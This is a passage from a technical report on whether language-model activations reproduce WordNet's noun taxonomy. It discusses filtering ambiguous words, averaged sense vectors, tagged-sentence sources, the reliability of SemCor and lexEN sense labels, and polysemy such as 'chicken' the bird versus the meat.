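Words with one sense tend to be rarer, more technical and lower in the hierarchy than words with several. Some filters also remove synonyms. For example, Nava and Wyart's procedure can keep either "taxi" or "cab" for their shared synset, but not both. Leaving out ambiguous words and synonyms can therefore affect the taxonomic correlation even if every remaining word has the right synset.

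| Change | Likely effect on the correlation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong synsets | Higher | Arithmetic, under the assumptions of the shrinkage formula |
| Rarer words | Lower, if the model has learned them less well | Measured for BERT's sentence completions, but not for this correlation |
| More technical words | Possibly higher, since words from one field appear in similar texts | Plausible |
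| Fewer general words | Either direction, depending on the remaining distances | Arithmetic |
| No synonyms | Possibly higher, if the model separates synonyms | Indirect evidence from classifiers |
| Contracted tree | Either direction | Nava and Wyart compared co-occurrence in the two trees, but not this correlation |

Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize how two words are related. With activations from LLaMA-3.1-8B, the F1 score was 0.25 above a random control for hypernyms, but only 0.10 above it for synonyms. A model that places synonyms far apart has a lower correlation, but this weakness doesn't show up if the list has no synonyms.

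Cao and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on direct hypernyms did worse on more distant ones. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the score fell below the random control for pairs nine links apart. A filter that changes the mix of near and distant pairs could therefore change such a classifier's score even if the model stays the same.

For a correlation, the spread of the tree distances matters as well. Suppose the model's distances rise in a straight line with tree distance, apart from random variation that is the same at every distance. If a filter multiplies the standard deviation of the tree distances by *u*, the part of the model's variation that follows the tree is multiplied by *u* too, while the random part stays the same. A correlation of *r* then becomes

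*r*(new) = *ur*/√(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

If *r* = 0.50, shrinking the spread of distances to 60 percent of its original size lowers the correlation to 0.33, and increasing the spread by 20 percent raises it to 0.57. Removing general words could shrink or increase the spread. The remaining words are mostly specific, and the distances between them may be similar if the words are in different branches, or vary widely if many of them belong to a few dense branches.

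This effect can cancel the benefit of removing ambiguous words. Suppose the true correlation on the full list is 0.50, but 20 percent of words have the wrong synset. The shrinkage formula then gives a measured correlation of 0.32. If a filter removes every wrong synset but also reduces the spread of distances to 60 percent, the measured correlation is 0.33. An experimenter comparing the two results would conclude that ambiguity hardly mattered, even though the wrong synsets had lowered the original correlation by more than a third.

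### How contraction moves words closer together

When an intermediate synset disappears, the words below it move up. Consider "dog", "wolf" and "bear". In WordNet, dogs and wolves are canines, and canines and bears are carnivores. "Canine" is also a kind of tooth, so a strict filter would remove it. If no synonym takes its place, dogs and wolves attach directly to "carnivore":

| Pair | Links in WordNet | Links without "canine" |
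|---|---|---|
| dog – wolf | 2 | 2 |
| dog – bear | 3 | 2 |

The contracted tree no longer separates dogs and wolves from dogs and bears, which would tend to lower the correlation for a model that places dogs closer to wolves than to bears. But contraction could raise the correlation if a model doesn't distinguish the levels that were removed.

Nava and Wyart's filter also shortens some paths by removing synsets that have no single-word name. The path from the sloping-land sense of "bank" to the financial institution loses three: "physical entity", "social group" and "financial institution". If everything else on the path remains, the distance falls from 12 links to 9, while the sloping land is still 1 link from "slope". Because the reduction depends on which concepts happen to have single-word names, it can change the correlation, whereas a uniform reduction would not.

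Nava and Wyart checked that words occur together less often as the distance between them increases, in both the original and the contracted hierarchy. They compared average co-occurrence at distances of up to six links, so their check shows that contraction preserves the general trend. A rank correlation measures whether individual pairs keep the right order, which these averages don't show.

None of these studies ran the same taxonomic test on its word list with and without the ambiguous words, so the net effect of leaving them out is still unknown, including its direction.

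## Do disambiguating contexts give a better match?

An experimenter who wants to keep "bank" on the list can put it in sentences that make its meaning clear. Each sense then gets its own vector, so the test can pair one vector with the institution synset and another with the synset for sloping land. This avoids matching one vector to ten synsets, but the choice of sentences can raise or lower the taxonomic correlation.

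### One vector for each sense

The usual method is a plain average, as in the sense vectors that Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, built from BERT:

*v*(sense) = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)/*n*

Here *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the activations at the word in *n* sentences that use it in this sense. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect sentences in which the word has a known sense.
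2. Run the model on each sentence and take the activation at the word, averaging over its tokens if there are several.
3. Average these activations over the sentences.
4. If a synset contains several words, average their sense vectors to get one vector for the synset.

Each activation also reflects the rest of its sentence. Averaging keeps what the sentences have in common, which should include the sense, and reduces what is specific to each. An example from Liétard and colleagues shows why the fourth step is useful. "Trial" in "a trial of skill" shares a synset with "test" in "a test of strength", so both belong in the same average. "Trial" in the court sense belongs in a different one.

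### Where the sentences come from

SemCor, the standard source of sense-tagged examples, covers only about 16 percent of WordNet's 206,949 senses. Those senses have 6.8 examples each on average, according to *Don't Neglect the Obvious* (Loureiro and Camacho-Collados, 2020). Many studies also set a minimum number of examples. *CALE* (2025) used only lemmas with at least ten tagged occurrences, in sentences of 10 to 100 words. Liétard and colleagues set the same minimum for nouns, which left 1,560 lemmas and 3,855 synsets, less than 5 percent of WordNet's noun synsets.

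Automatic tagging can supply more tagged examples. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to relabel all 226,036 tagged words in SemCor. This cost $866 with GPT-5.5 and $155 with the open model Gemma 4 31B, or about $3,800 and $690 per million words. Examples of rare senses cost more because most of the occurrences tagged have other senses. If one use of "bank" in a thousand refers to the flight maneuver, finding 20 examples means tagging about 20,000 occurrences, for roughly $77 or $14 at these rates. The next section covers how accurate such labels are.

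Words with a single sense need no tagging, so Loureiro and Camacho-Collados searched 53 gigabytes of web text and Wikipedia for words such as "keypad" and collected up to 100 sentences for each of 98,494 senses. Together with SemCor, these sentences cover 57 percent of WordNet's senses. They need some filtering because, for example, "Inception" usually refers to a film rather than the noun in WordNet. The method also adds nothing for ambiguous words, whose coverage stays at 26 percent. An ambiguous word's synset can still benefit if it contains an unambiguous synonym. The synset for the financial institution includes "depository financial institution", but the one for sloping land contains only "bank".

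A language model can also write the sentences. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write 100 sentences for each of the four senses of 100 words. They then asked a model to choose the right definition and measured whether putting a sentence before the question made the intended answer more likely. For 31 of the 400 senses (7.75 percent), the sentences did not reliably do so. The model may have already favored some of these senses, which would leave little room for improvement. For example, when asked about "run" with no sentence, it gave "move fast by using one's feet" a probability of 93 percent.

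That check is useful but misses some problems. The definition "move fast by using one's feet" belongs to the verb "run", but its sample sentence has Taylor going "for a run", where "run" is a noun. A test of WordNet's noun hierarchy would pair this activation with the wrong part of the database. Generated sentences also tend to illustrate a sense clearly, as dictionary examples do. Teglia and colleagues found that activations separate senses much better in dictionary examples than in running text, so a good match on generated sentences may not carry over to ordinary writing.

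WordNet's example sentences are free and already tied to a synset, but there are few of them. Cao and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Lin and Ng that used these examples and obtained about 4,000 pairs of senses. Short cues such as "river bank" take the least effort, but with a single cue there are no other sentences to average out the influence of "river" on the vector. WordNet also lists "riverbank" as a separate, more specific concept under the sloping-land sense of "bank", so the cue may select a slightly different synset from the one intended.

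| Source | Coverage | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemCor | About 16% of senses | Free | Few examples for most senses |
| Automatic tagging | Any sense that occurs in the text | $155 to $866 for 226,036 words | Labeling errors; rare senses need a lot of text |
| Unambiguous words | 57% of senses, together with SemCor | Free, apart from processing the text | No new examples of ambiguous words |
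| Generated sentences | Any sense | Depends on the model | Unusually clear examples; need checking |
| WordNet's examples | Only synsets that have one | Free | Usually too few to average |
| Short cues | Any sense with a suitable cue | Almost free | The cue remains in the vector |

### Do activations match the tagged sense?

An early study, *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (Ferret, 2021), replaced a word in a SemCor sentence about the tsunamis since "the 1946 disaster". SemCor labels "disaster" with its synset, and WordNet lists related words. Ferret replaced "disaster" with its synonym "catastrophe" and then with its hypernym "misfortune", and compared the activations at that position. In ELMo, a model slightly older than BERT, the cosine similarity to "disaster" was 0.89 for "catastrophe" and 0.55 for "misfortune".

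Ferret repeated this with 5,241 nouns in 41,079 sentences, about 4.5 sentences per sense. The candidates for each noun were its synonyms, hypernyms, hyponyms (more specific concepts) and sisters, which share a hypernym with it. Ferret also added the ten nearest neighbors from word2vec-style static vectors that were not already among these relatives. The table shows the percentage of times each type of candidate came first.

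| Type of candidate | Tree distance | Random order | BERT layer 1 | BERT layer 8 | BERT layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0 | 5.3 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 35.1 |
| Hypernym | 1 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 11.2 |
| Hyponym | 1 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Sister | 2 | 29.5 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Static neighbor | varies | 44.0 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 33.5 |

In layer 8, synonyms came first about seven times as often as they would in a random order, and sisters about a quarter as often. This broadly follows tree distance, but only one candidate can come first, so a low score for sisters doesn't mean their activations are far away. All the WordNet relatives are also within two links, so the larger hierarchy remains untested.

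Context seems to have contributed little to the result. BERT ranked a synonym first in 33.5 percent of sentences in layer 1, where context has had little effect, and its best layer was only about three percentage points higher. ELMo did best in its input layer, which uses no context, with 30.9 percent, compared with 26.9 percent in its top layer. The tags may have helped mostly by selecting the right candidates from WordNet.

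Ferret also ran a version without tags, in which BERT's layer 8 ranked a synonym first for only 21.4 percent of the nouns. The drop from 36.7 percent doesn't measure the benefit of tagging, because other conditions changed too. The candidates were all neighbors from static vectors, the sentences came from newspapers, and a relative under any sense counted as correct. BERT also split about half the words into pieces, compared with about a quarter before.

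In another 2021 study, which Cao and colleagues describe, Garcia took sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach" and replaced "coach" with "bus" or "bicycle". BERT's activation for the original word was closer to the synonym's than to the other word's in fewer than half the cases, whereas with static vectors the synonym was closer in more than half. Garcia suggested that BERT relies too heavily on the surrounding sentence. But that can't easily explain why the wrong word came out closer, because all three words share the sentence, which should make both pairs more alike.

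### How much context helps with hypernyms

The closest recent test comes from Cao and colleagues (2026), who built classifiers of word relations using individual tagged occurrences from SemCor. Their data cover 10,409 noun synsets and exclude pairs of words from the same sentence. No word appeared in both training and testing. They trained the classifiers on direct hypernyms only, then also tested them on pairs two to nine links apart.

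Cao and colleagues trained new classifiers with either the word or its context removed, to separate the influence of the two. To remove the word, they masked it for the encoder model ModernBERT. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, which reads from left to right, they took the activation just before the word. To remove the context, they made every token attend only to itself, or to all tokens equally. They report scores as F1 above a random control.

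| Model and pairs | Score | Average change without the word | Average change without proper context |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, direct hypernyms | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 2 to 9 links | 0.15 | −0.24 | +0.07 |
| ModernBERT, direct hypernyms | 0.23 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| ModernBERT, 2 to 9 links | 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

For LLaMA, the word mattered far more than its context, and on distant pairs the scores were higher on average without proper context. ModernBERT benefited from context in both cases, perhaps because it can use the words on both sides. Each average in the last column includes versions in which the word was also hidden, so it doesn't measure exactly how context affects a normal activation. The activations also came from the final layer, which may not be the best for separating senses.

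Static fastText vectors scored 0.12 for direct hypernyms, about half LLaMA's score, but the two models differ in size and training as well as in their use of context. None of these studies measured the correlation between averaged sense vectors and tree distances both with and without disambiguating contexts, so whether such contexts improve the correlation is still an open question. For left-to-right models, the gain could be small.

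### Definitions that name the hypernym

Some sentences reveal the relations that the test is supposed to detect. WordNet's glosses are the clearest case, because a definition usually names a broader category and then narrows it down. The gloss for the institution sense of "bank" begins with its hypernym, "a financial institution", and the gloss for the sloping land sense contains its hypernym, "slope".

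*Does He Wink or Does He Nod?* (Senel and Schütze, 2021) lists glosses for five sister concepts under singing, and all five contain the word "singing". "A cappella singing" is "singing without instrumental accompaniment", and "crooning" is "singing in a soft low tone". Suppose we assign each distinct word in these two glosses a random vector and average the vectors in each gloss. The glosses have four and six words and share one, so the overlap formula for random vectors gives a cosine of 1/√24, or about 0.20. Vectors built from glosses can therefore reproduce part of the hierarchy even if the model has learned nothing.

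A weaker form of this leak can occur when the target word appears in another word's definition. A 2021 study by Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, also described by Cao and colleagues, took its occurrences from WordNet glosses whose content words people had tagged. This gave the study 230,215 hypernym pairs and good coverage of ambiguous words. But a word in a gloss often appears near words for related concepts, so its activation could include information about those concepts.

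Generated sentences can have the same problem if the prompt includes the gloss, because the model may reuse its wording. Discarding any sentence that names a hypernym of the target sense removes the most obvious hints, though it won't catch every paraphrase.

### Sense vectors filled in from WordNet

Ready-made sense vectors can have a more serious flaw. Loureiro and Jorge wanted a vector for every sense in WordNet, although SemCor provided examples for only 16.11 percent. They filled the gaps in three stages:

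| Stage | Source of the missing vectors | Senses covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tagged sentences | 16.11% |
| 1 | Average of the synonyms in the same synset | 26.97% |
| 2 | Average of other synsets under the same hypernym | 74.70% |
| 3 | Average of a broad category, such as animals | 100% |

If SemCor has no example of a particular kind of bird, its vector is the average of the vectors for other birds under the same hypernym. Two missing birds under that hypernym therefore get the same vector, with a cosine distance of zero. Treating their closeness as evidence that the vectors match WordNet is circular, because averaging over WordNet's hierarchy made them identical. The result would be much the same if the tagged sentences had supplied random vectors.

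This affects most of the data, since about 73 percent of the vectors come from the second and third stages. About 93 percent of pairs drawn at random from all senses contain at least one such vector. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados found that only 22 percent of the vectors were unique. Adding their sentences for unambiguous words raised the share to 68 percent.

Filling the gaps helped Loureiro and Jorge identify the senses of words in text, raising their F1 score from 68.9 to 73.8. Adding vectors built from glosses raised it to 75.4. *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) extended the approach to 14 models with a new way of combining layers, still using WordNet. A taxonomic test, however, should use only senses that have their own tagged sentences, and should leave out the gloss vectors. If some filled-in vectors have to stay, running the whole procedure on random starting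 vectors shows how much correlation the procedure creates by itself.

### When topic passes for taxonomy

Two senses can get similar vectors just because their example sentences share a topic and words. Suppose each activation is the sum of a sense part and a topic part of equal length, and different parts are at right angles. If the examples for two unrelated senses all come from one article about floods, the senses' vectors have a cosine of 0.5. If the examples cover many topics, averaging shrinks the topic parts and the cosine approaches zero.

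This is a concern with SemCor, where all the examples of a rare sense may come from one text. Cao and colleagues removed pairs of words from the same sentence partly because they suspected that such pairs had made Limisiewicz and Mareček's test easier. Removing pairs from the same text would be a stricter precaution.

A shared topic can raise or lower the correlation. Riverside texts mention both banks and slopes, which WordNet places one link apart, so the shared topic improves the match. Financial texts mention both banks and tellers, but WordNet classes a bank as a group and a teller as a person, so bringing their vectors together makes the match worse.

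Nava and Wyart found that words close in the hierarchy tend to occur together, so topic probably raises the correlation. Removing all topical information would therefore also remove some taxonomic information. It is more realistic to measure how much of the match the context words can produce alone.

### Too few sentences, or a cue that comes too late

Poorly chosen contexts can also hide a match. With only a few sentences per sense, much of each vector still reflects those particular sentences. Teglia and colleagues found average cosines for SemCor in layer 7 of DeBERTa-v3 of 0.61 within a sense and 0.48 between senses of the same word, which allow a rough estimate of how much.

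Suppose every activation has a length of 1. Then 0.48 of its squared length is common to all uses of the word, 0.13 is specific to the sense, and the remaining 0.39 is specific to the sentence. Averaging *n* independent sentences divides the last part by *n* and leaves the others unchanged. In the difference between the vectors for two senses of a word, the share that comes from the senses is then

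0.13/(0.13 + 0.39/*n*) = *n*/(*n* + 3)

| Sentences per sense | Share of the difference due to the senses | Cosine between the two sense vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 77% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 91% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.78 |

With SemCor's average of 6.8 examples, about 69 percent of the difference would come from the senses. The exact figures depend on the model and layer, and sentences from the same text are less independent than the calculation assumes. Still, a few dozen sentences per sense is probably a better target than a handful.

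The last column shows why every sense should have the same number of sentences. The cosine rises from 0.48 to 0.78 although the model and the meanings stay the same, because averaging removes differences between individual sentences. If common senses have 50 examples each and rare ones have two, the common senses will look closer together for this reason alone.

Loureiro and Camacho-Collados found that disambiguation scores stopped improving after two examples per unambiguous word, but a taxonomic test may need more. Disambiguation only requires the correct sense to be the nearest candidate, while a taxonomic correlation uses the distances between all pairs, including pairs that are far apart.

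More sentences don't help a left-to-right model if the cue comes after the ambiguous word, as in "She runs a successful company with over twenty employees", a sample sentence from the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The late cue did no harm in their test because the question came after the whole sentence, but anyone building sense vectors from such sentences should first reword them so that the cue comes before the word.

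### A worked procedure for "bank"

Matched sentence frames avoid most of these problems. Each pair of frames has the same structure and differs only in a cue that comes before the target word:

- The river was high, so we walked to the ___.
- The loan was ready, so we walked to the ___.

The test then proceeds as follows.

1. **Choose the synsets before looking at the model's vectors.** For "bank", these are the sloping land and the institution, with "slope" and "credit union" as their neighbors.
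2. **Write about 30 pairs of frames with varied wording.** None should contain a test word or the name of one of its hypernyms, so "slope" and "institution" are not allowed.
3. **Put every test word into every frame.** "The loan was ready, so we walked to the slope" is odd, but it is grammatical and gives "slope" the same context as "bank".
4. **Take the activation at the test word from a middle layer.** Choose the layer using other words, and average over the tokens of "credit union".
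5. **Compare words only within the same frame, then average the distances over all the frames with the same type of cue.** The loan frames give the distances for "bank" as an institution, and the river frames give those for the sloping land.
6. **Add control words with one sense, such as "museum".** If the river frames also move "museum" toward "slope", topic can cause such a shift without any change of meaning.

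If the model separates the senses as WordNet does, "bank" should be closer to "credit union" in the loan frames and closer to "slope" in the river frames. The measure is a word's distance to "slope" minus its distance to "credit union", so a positive result means the word is closer to "credit union". The figures in this example are invented.

| Word | Loan frames | River frames | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
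| bank | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| museum | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

Here the change of topic shifts the control word "museum" by 0.10, while "bank" shifts by 0.40, about 0.30 more. A real test would need several control words, since any one could behave unusually. It would also have to exclude the distance between the two senses of "bank", because no single frame can express both.

Within a frame, the words before the blank are the same for every test word. A vector built from those words alone gives every pair a distance of zero, so the context by itself can't produce a correlation. Frames therefore work well for a short list of words, but few frames suit hundreds of very different nouns.

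For a longer list, the experimenter can use ordinary sentences, with equal numbers per synset and as many different source texts as possible. The experimenter then has to measure the context-only baseline, either by averaging the static vectors of the other words in each sentence or by hiding the target word, as Cao and colleagues did, and using the resulting activation. The experimenter averages these vectors for each synset and correlates the distances between the averages with the same tree distances.

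Suppose the full sense vectors have a taxonomic correlation of 0.40 and the context-only vectors have one of 0.30. Subtracting one from the other would be wrong because the two sets of distances overlap. If they have a correlation of 0.60 with each other, the partial correlation, which removes the part of the match that context-only distances can predict, is

(0.40 − 0.60 × 0.30)/√((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.29

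This is probably a conservative estimate of how well the sense vectors match WordNet, because it also discards any real taxonomic information in the context words.

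## How reliable and how fine-grained are the sense labels?

Tests that use disambiguating contexts depend on sense labels, which people or, increasingly, language models assign. The damage from wrong labels depends on how often labelers err and how far apart the confused senses are in WordNet.

### A benchmark with corrected labels

Philippov and colleagues, who relabeled SemCor with two language models, also built a disambiguation benchmark called lexEN. They started from 4,917 occurrences of ambiguous words in standard test texts. Another team had corrected the labels for these occurrences in 2022. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 labeled every occurrence, and at least six disagreed with the existing label in 363 cases. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each of these cases. They didn't see the existing label, but the software highlighted senses that were plausible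 according to earlier annotations or models.

If two lexicographers agreed, their choice became the label. This replaced 211 labels and confirmed 96. The researchers dropped the other 56 cases, which left 4,861.

The models receive the text and WordNet's candidate senses with their definitions, and pick one sense. The table shows the percentage correct when the same answers are scored against three sets of labels.

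| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| ConSeC (specialized system, 2021) | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Always the first sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

The top three models are statistically tied. Gemma 4 31B, the open model that relabeled SemCor, scored 93.4 percent. Labels from either relabeling model should therefore be correct more than 90 percent of the time on similar text.

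GPT-5.5 seemed to get 14.6 percent of the cases wrong when scored against the original labels. Correcting the labels cut that error rate by 10.2 percentage points, or about 70 percent. This drop is the study's main evidence that labels now limit measured progress more than models do. When the best systems differ by less than a point, a few percent of wrong labels can change which one ranks first.

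However, the selection of cases favors language models. The lexicographers could change a label only where GPT-5.5's answer differed from it, so any mistakes the model shares with the old labels remain. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, close to GPT-5.5's 3.8, so the gains aren't specific to GPT-5.5. Five other model families unanimously disagreed with only 16 of the 4,554 unreviewed labels, but that check can't find errors common to all models. It would be more informative to have lexicographers review randomly chosen cases, which the study doesn't do.

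### How many SemCor labels are wrong?

SemCor, the usual source of tagged sentences, matters more for taxonomic tests. GPT-5.5 disagreed with 21.3 percent of SemCor's labels, and Gemma with 21.9 percent. For verbs, the disagreement rate was about 30 percent.

A disagreement between two labels doesn't show which one is wrong, so Philippov and colleagues tested the GPT-5.5 labels indirectly. They retrained three older disambiguation systems on them and changed nothing else. All three improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the test texts, scored against the original human labels. A system that had only learned GPT-5.5's labeling tendencies should have scored worse on those labels. The new labels are probably better overall, though this result doesn't show how many of the changes were correct.

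The improvement came entirely from cases where the correct answer is not WordNet's first sense, on which accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points. Accuracy on first-sense cases fell slightly. Relabeling also lowered the share of first senses in SemCor from 73.7 to 68.1 percent. The original annotators seem to have chosen the first sense too often, which makes the first-sense rule look more accurate on SemCor than it is. WordNet's frequency counts come from the same annotation project, so they could also overstate how common first senses are.

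By the shrinkage formula, one wrong label in five would lower a taxonomic correlation by more than a third, and one in twenty by about a tenth. The loss should be smaller for averaged sense vectors, because an average in which 20 percent of the sentences belong to an unrelated sense still points almost in the right direction, as the 80:20 mixture of "bank" showed. Averaging does not protect a sense with only two or three tagged sentences in this way, since one wrong label would make up a third or a half of the average.

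### Does the order of the senses give the answer away?

The benchmark lists candidate senses in WordNet's order, so always picking the first one scores 61.6 percent. Models might rely on this order instead of identifying the meaning. To check, Philippov and colleagues shuffled the candidates for five models and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

With the candidates in random order, the first one was correct 25.2 percent of the time, but the models' accuracy fell by only 0.23 points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 had the only clear drop, of 0.76 points. The models chose the same sense under both orders in about 96 percent of cases. They picked the first candidate about 58 percent of the time when it was the most frequent sense, compared with about 23 percent in random order.

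Shuffling the list rules out a shortcut based on position, but not a preference learned in training for common senses, which the model may recognize anywhere on the list. The scores do limit how strong that preference can be. The first sense is wrong in 38.4 percent of cases, while GPT-5.5 is wrong in only 4.4 percent. Even if all its mistakes fell among the cases where a rarer sense is correct, it would get at least 88 percent of those right.

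### How often do experts agree?

All three lexicographers chose the same sense in only 35.5 percent of the 363 disputed cases. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54. Agreement fell as the number of candidate senses rose, from 52.5 percent for words with two to 27 percent for words with eight or more.

These cases are unusually hard, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary text. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues in which a human expert's answers on 400 randomly chosen cases scored 91.25 against the 2022 labels.

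Sometimes none of the WordNet senses fits. At least one lexicographer declined to choose a sense in 77 of the 363 cases. For example, one text expresses a wish that political leaders were "mute", but the only sense available describes people who are unable to speak.

Many disagreements disappear with coarser senses. Philippov and colleagues regraded the same choices with Glite, an inventory that merges related WordNet senses. Unanimous agreement rose to 63.1 percent and kappa to 0.74. Merging senses can only increase the share of matching answers, so the researchers also tried 1,000 random mergers with groups of the same sizes. These raised kappa by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.20 for Glite, so Glite does merge senses that experts find hard to tell apart. The researchers' company developed Glite for teaching English, but three public inventories also raised agreement, by smaller amounts.

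Coarser senses also help the models. They raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the 307 disputed cases that stayed in the benchmark from 66.1 to 87.0 percent. With WordNet's senses, the three top models agreed with the lexicographers (average kappa 0.55) slightly less than the lexicographers agreed with each other (0.60). With Glite, both figures were about 0.81. The models still trail the experts on fine distinctions, so the labels are not the only limit.

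### Small differences in meaning, large distances in the tree

Agreement statistics weight all confusions between senses equally, but some matter less than others in a taxonomic test. For example, one corrected label was for "the past week". The old sense was seven days starting on Sunday, and the new one is any seven days. Both senses are periods of time, so the mistake would hardly affect a tree distance.

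For "country" in "the mood varies widely from country to country", two lexicographers chose the territory, and one chose the political body but wrote that the territory was also possible. WordNet classes the territory as a physical entity and the political body as a group, which is an abstraction. Georgiev and Georgiev describe physical entity and abstraction as two of only three branches directly below the root, "entity". A choice that one lexicographer found nearly arbitrary therefore changes the word's classification at every level below the root.

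The upper branches of WordNet are a poor guide to which senses lexicographers treat as one meaning. Philippov and colleagues compared several ways of grouping the senses of 100 ambiguous words with the groupings in five professional dictionaries. Glite matched the dictionaries' consensus best, at 76.5 percent, and grouping senses by their top-level WordNet hypernym did worst, at 40.6 percent.

### "Chicken" the bird and "chicken" the meat

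"Chicken" is an example of regular polysemy. Open English Wordnet lists four noun senses: the meat, the bird, a coward, and a contest of nerve. Merriam-Webster puts the bird and its meat under a single sense.

BEHAVIOR's *chicken.n.01*, a page from a Stanford project on simulated household tasks, gives WordNet's full chain for the meat:

chicken (meat) → poultry → bird (meat) → meat → food → solid → matter → physical entity → entity

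For the bird, CSC's *WordNet*, an online edition from Finland, gives the first two steps, "domestic fowl" and "gallinaceous bird". The rest is the usual chain for birds:

chicken (bird) → domestic fowl → gallinaceous bird → bird → vertebrate → chordate → animal → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity

The WordNet hypernym chains for chicken the meat and chicken the bird meet at "physical entity", 7 links above the meat and 11 above the bird, so the two senses are 18 links apart. River bank and savings bank have unrelated meanings but are only 12 links apart. The bird sense of "chicken" is also closer to river bank (13 links) than to the meat sense.

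Suppose the two uses of "chicken" are close together in a model and both are far from sloping land. The model distances below are invented.

| Pair | Model distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| chicken (bird) – chicken (meat) | 0.3 | 18 |
| chicken (bird) – sloping land | 0.8 | 13 |
| chicken (meat) – sloping land | 0.9 | 11 |

Most people would find the model's distances sensible, but their order is exactly the reverse of the tree's, so Spearman's correlation is −1 even though every sense label is correct.

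The problem takes a different form with static vectors. The first-sense rule assigns "chicken" to the meat, which is 18 links from "bantam", although the bird is only 2 links from "bantam". Whether the meat is the wrong choice depends on which use dominates the vector. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) trained classifiers on words that name only animals or only foods, then applied them to words that name both. The classifiers recognized each word as an animal or a food according to its main sense, although the researchers had expected edible animals to show both kinds of properties.

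A difference between a word's contextual activations in two uses may not mean that the word has two stored senses. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) compared people's judgments with cosine similarities from the model BERT Large, using sentences such as one about a chicken that tasted marinated and one about a chicken that pecked at its food. "Seagull", which has no established meat sense, showed a similar pattern to "chicken" and "lamb". The surrounding words may therefore account for much of the difference between a word's animal and food uses.

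### Merging related senses

One remedy is to merge senses that people rarely distinguish, as Glite does. Across the 100 words in the dictionary comparison, Glite averages 2.86 groups per word and WordNet averages 4.44 senses. The five dictionaries average 3.24, so Glite merges slightly more than they do.

A merged sense still needs a position in the tree, and a list of merged senses doesn't supply one. The experimenter could use the closest shared hypernym. The sloping land and the slope in a road would then both become "slope", one level up. But the bird and the meat would become "physical entity", which loses most of the detail WordNet records about either. Keeping only one of the two positions preserves the detail but requires the experimenter to choose a sense again. Taking the shorter distance for each pair brings back the closest-sense rule and its problems.

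Merging therefore helps most when the senses are already close together in the WordNet tree, where the choice between them matters least. It doesn't help with "chicken" unless the experimenter also decides what the tree distance should be.

WordNet does connect the two senses. In Open English Wordnet (2024), a separate link marks the meat as part of the bird. Counting part links as well as hypernym links would reduce the distance from 18 to 1. But the test would then measure a mixture of relations, and a high score would no longer be evidence of a taxonomy.

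### Separating only homonyms

A more cautious approach separates only unrelated meanings. WordNet doesn't mark which senses are unrelated, but *Homonymy Information for English WordNet* (Hall Maudslay and Teufel, 2022) adds this information by linking WordNet to the Oxford English Dictionary, which gives words of different origin separate entries even when they share a spelling. For instance, the river "bank" comes from Old Norse and the financial "bank" from the Romance languages.

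The method has three steps:

1. Turn every definition of a word, from both dictionaries, into a vector with a language model.
2. For each WordNet sense, find the most similar Oxford definition.
3. Assign the sense to the entry that contains this definition.

On 196 words the researchers labeled by hand, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for always choosing the entry with the most senses. On the first 100 words, two annotators agreed on the entry 97.6 percent of the time but on the exact Oxford sense only 80.4 percent of the time. People find it much easier to tell unrelated meanings apart than related ones.

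The same seems to hold for models. Ellinger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Proietti and colleagues, in which the activations of models such as BERT and DeBERTa distinguished homonymous senses with 95 percent accuracy. The best layers in Teglia and colleagues' study scored about 70 on WordNet's full set of senses. The two studies used different data, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

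Of 21,740 WordNet words with several senses, Hall Maudslay and Teufel identified only 297 as homonyms. They deliberately err toward treating meanings as related, and merge Oxford entries that may share an origin. Without these mergers, the count is 961. The shorter list includes "bank" but not "bass", although the fish and the musical range are unrelated. The method's F1 of 0.97 measures how well it assigns senses to entries, not how complete the list is.

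This remedy leaves most of the problem unsolved for a taxonomic test. Neither "chicken" nor "plant" is on the list. The bird, the meat, the coward and the contest would therefore count as one meaning with four positions in the tree, and the factory and the organism would also count as one meaning. The annotation is more useful for sorting words than for replacing senses, since an experimenter can use it to report homonyms such as "bank" separately.

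### Broad semantic classes

Another option is to replace synsets with a few dozen broad classes. *Systematic word meta-sense extension* (2023) uses CoreLex, a set of 39 classes, including ANIMAL and FOOD, that Buitelaar built on top of WordNet in 1998. WordNet's own topic files offer a similar division, known as supersenses.

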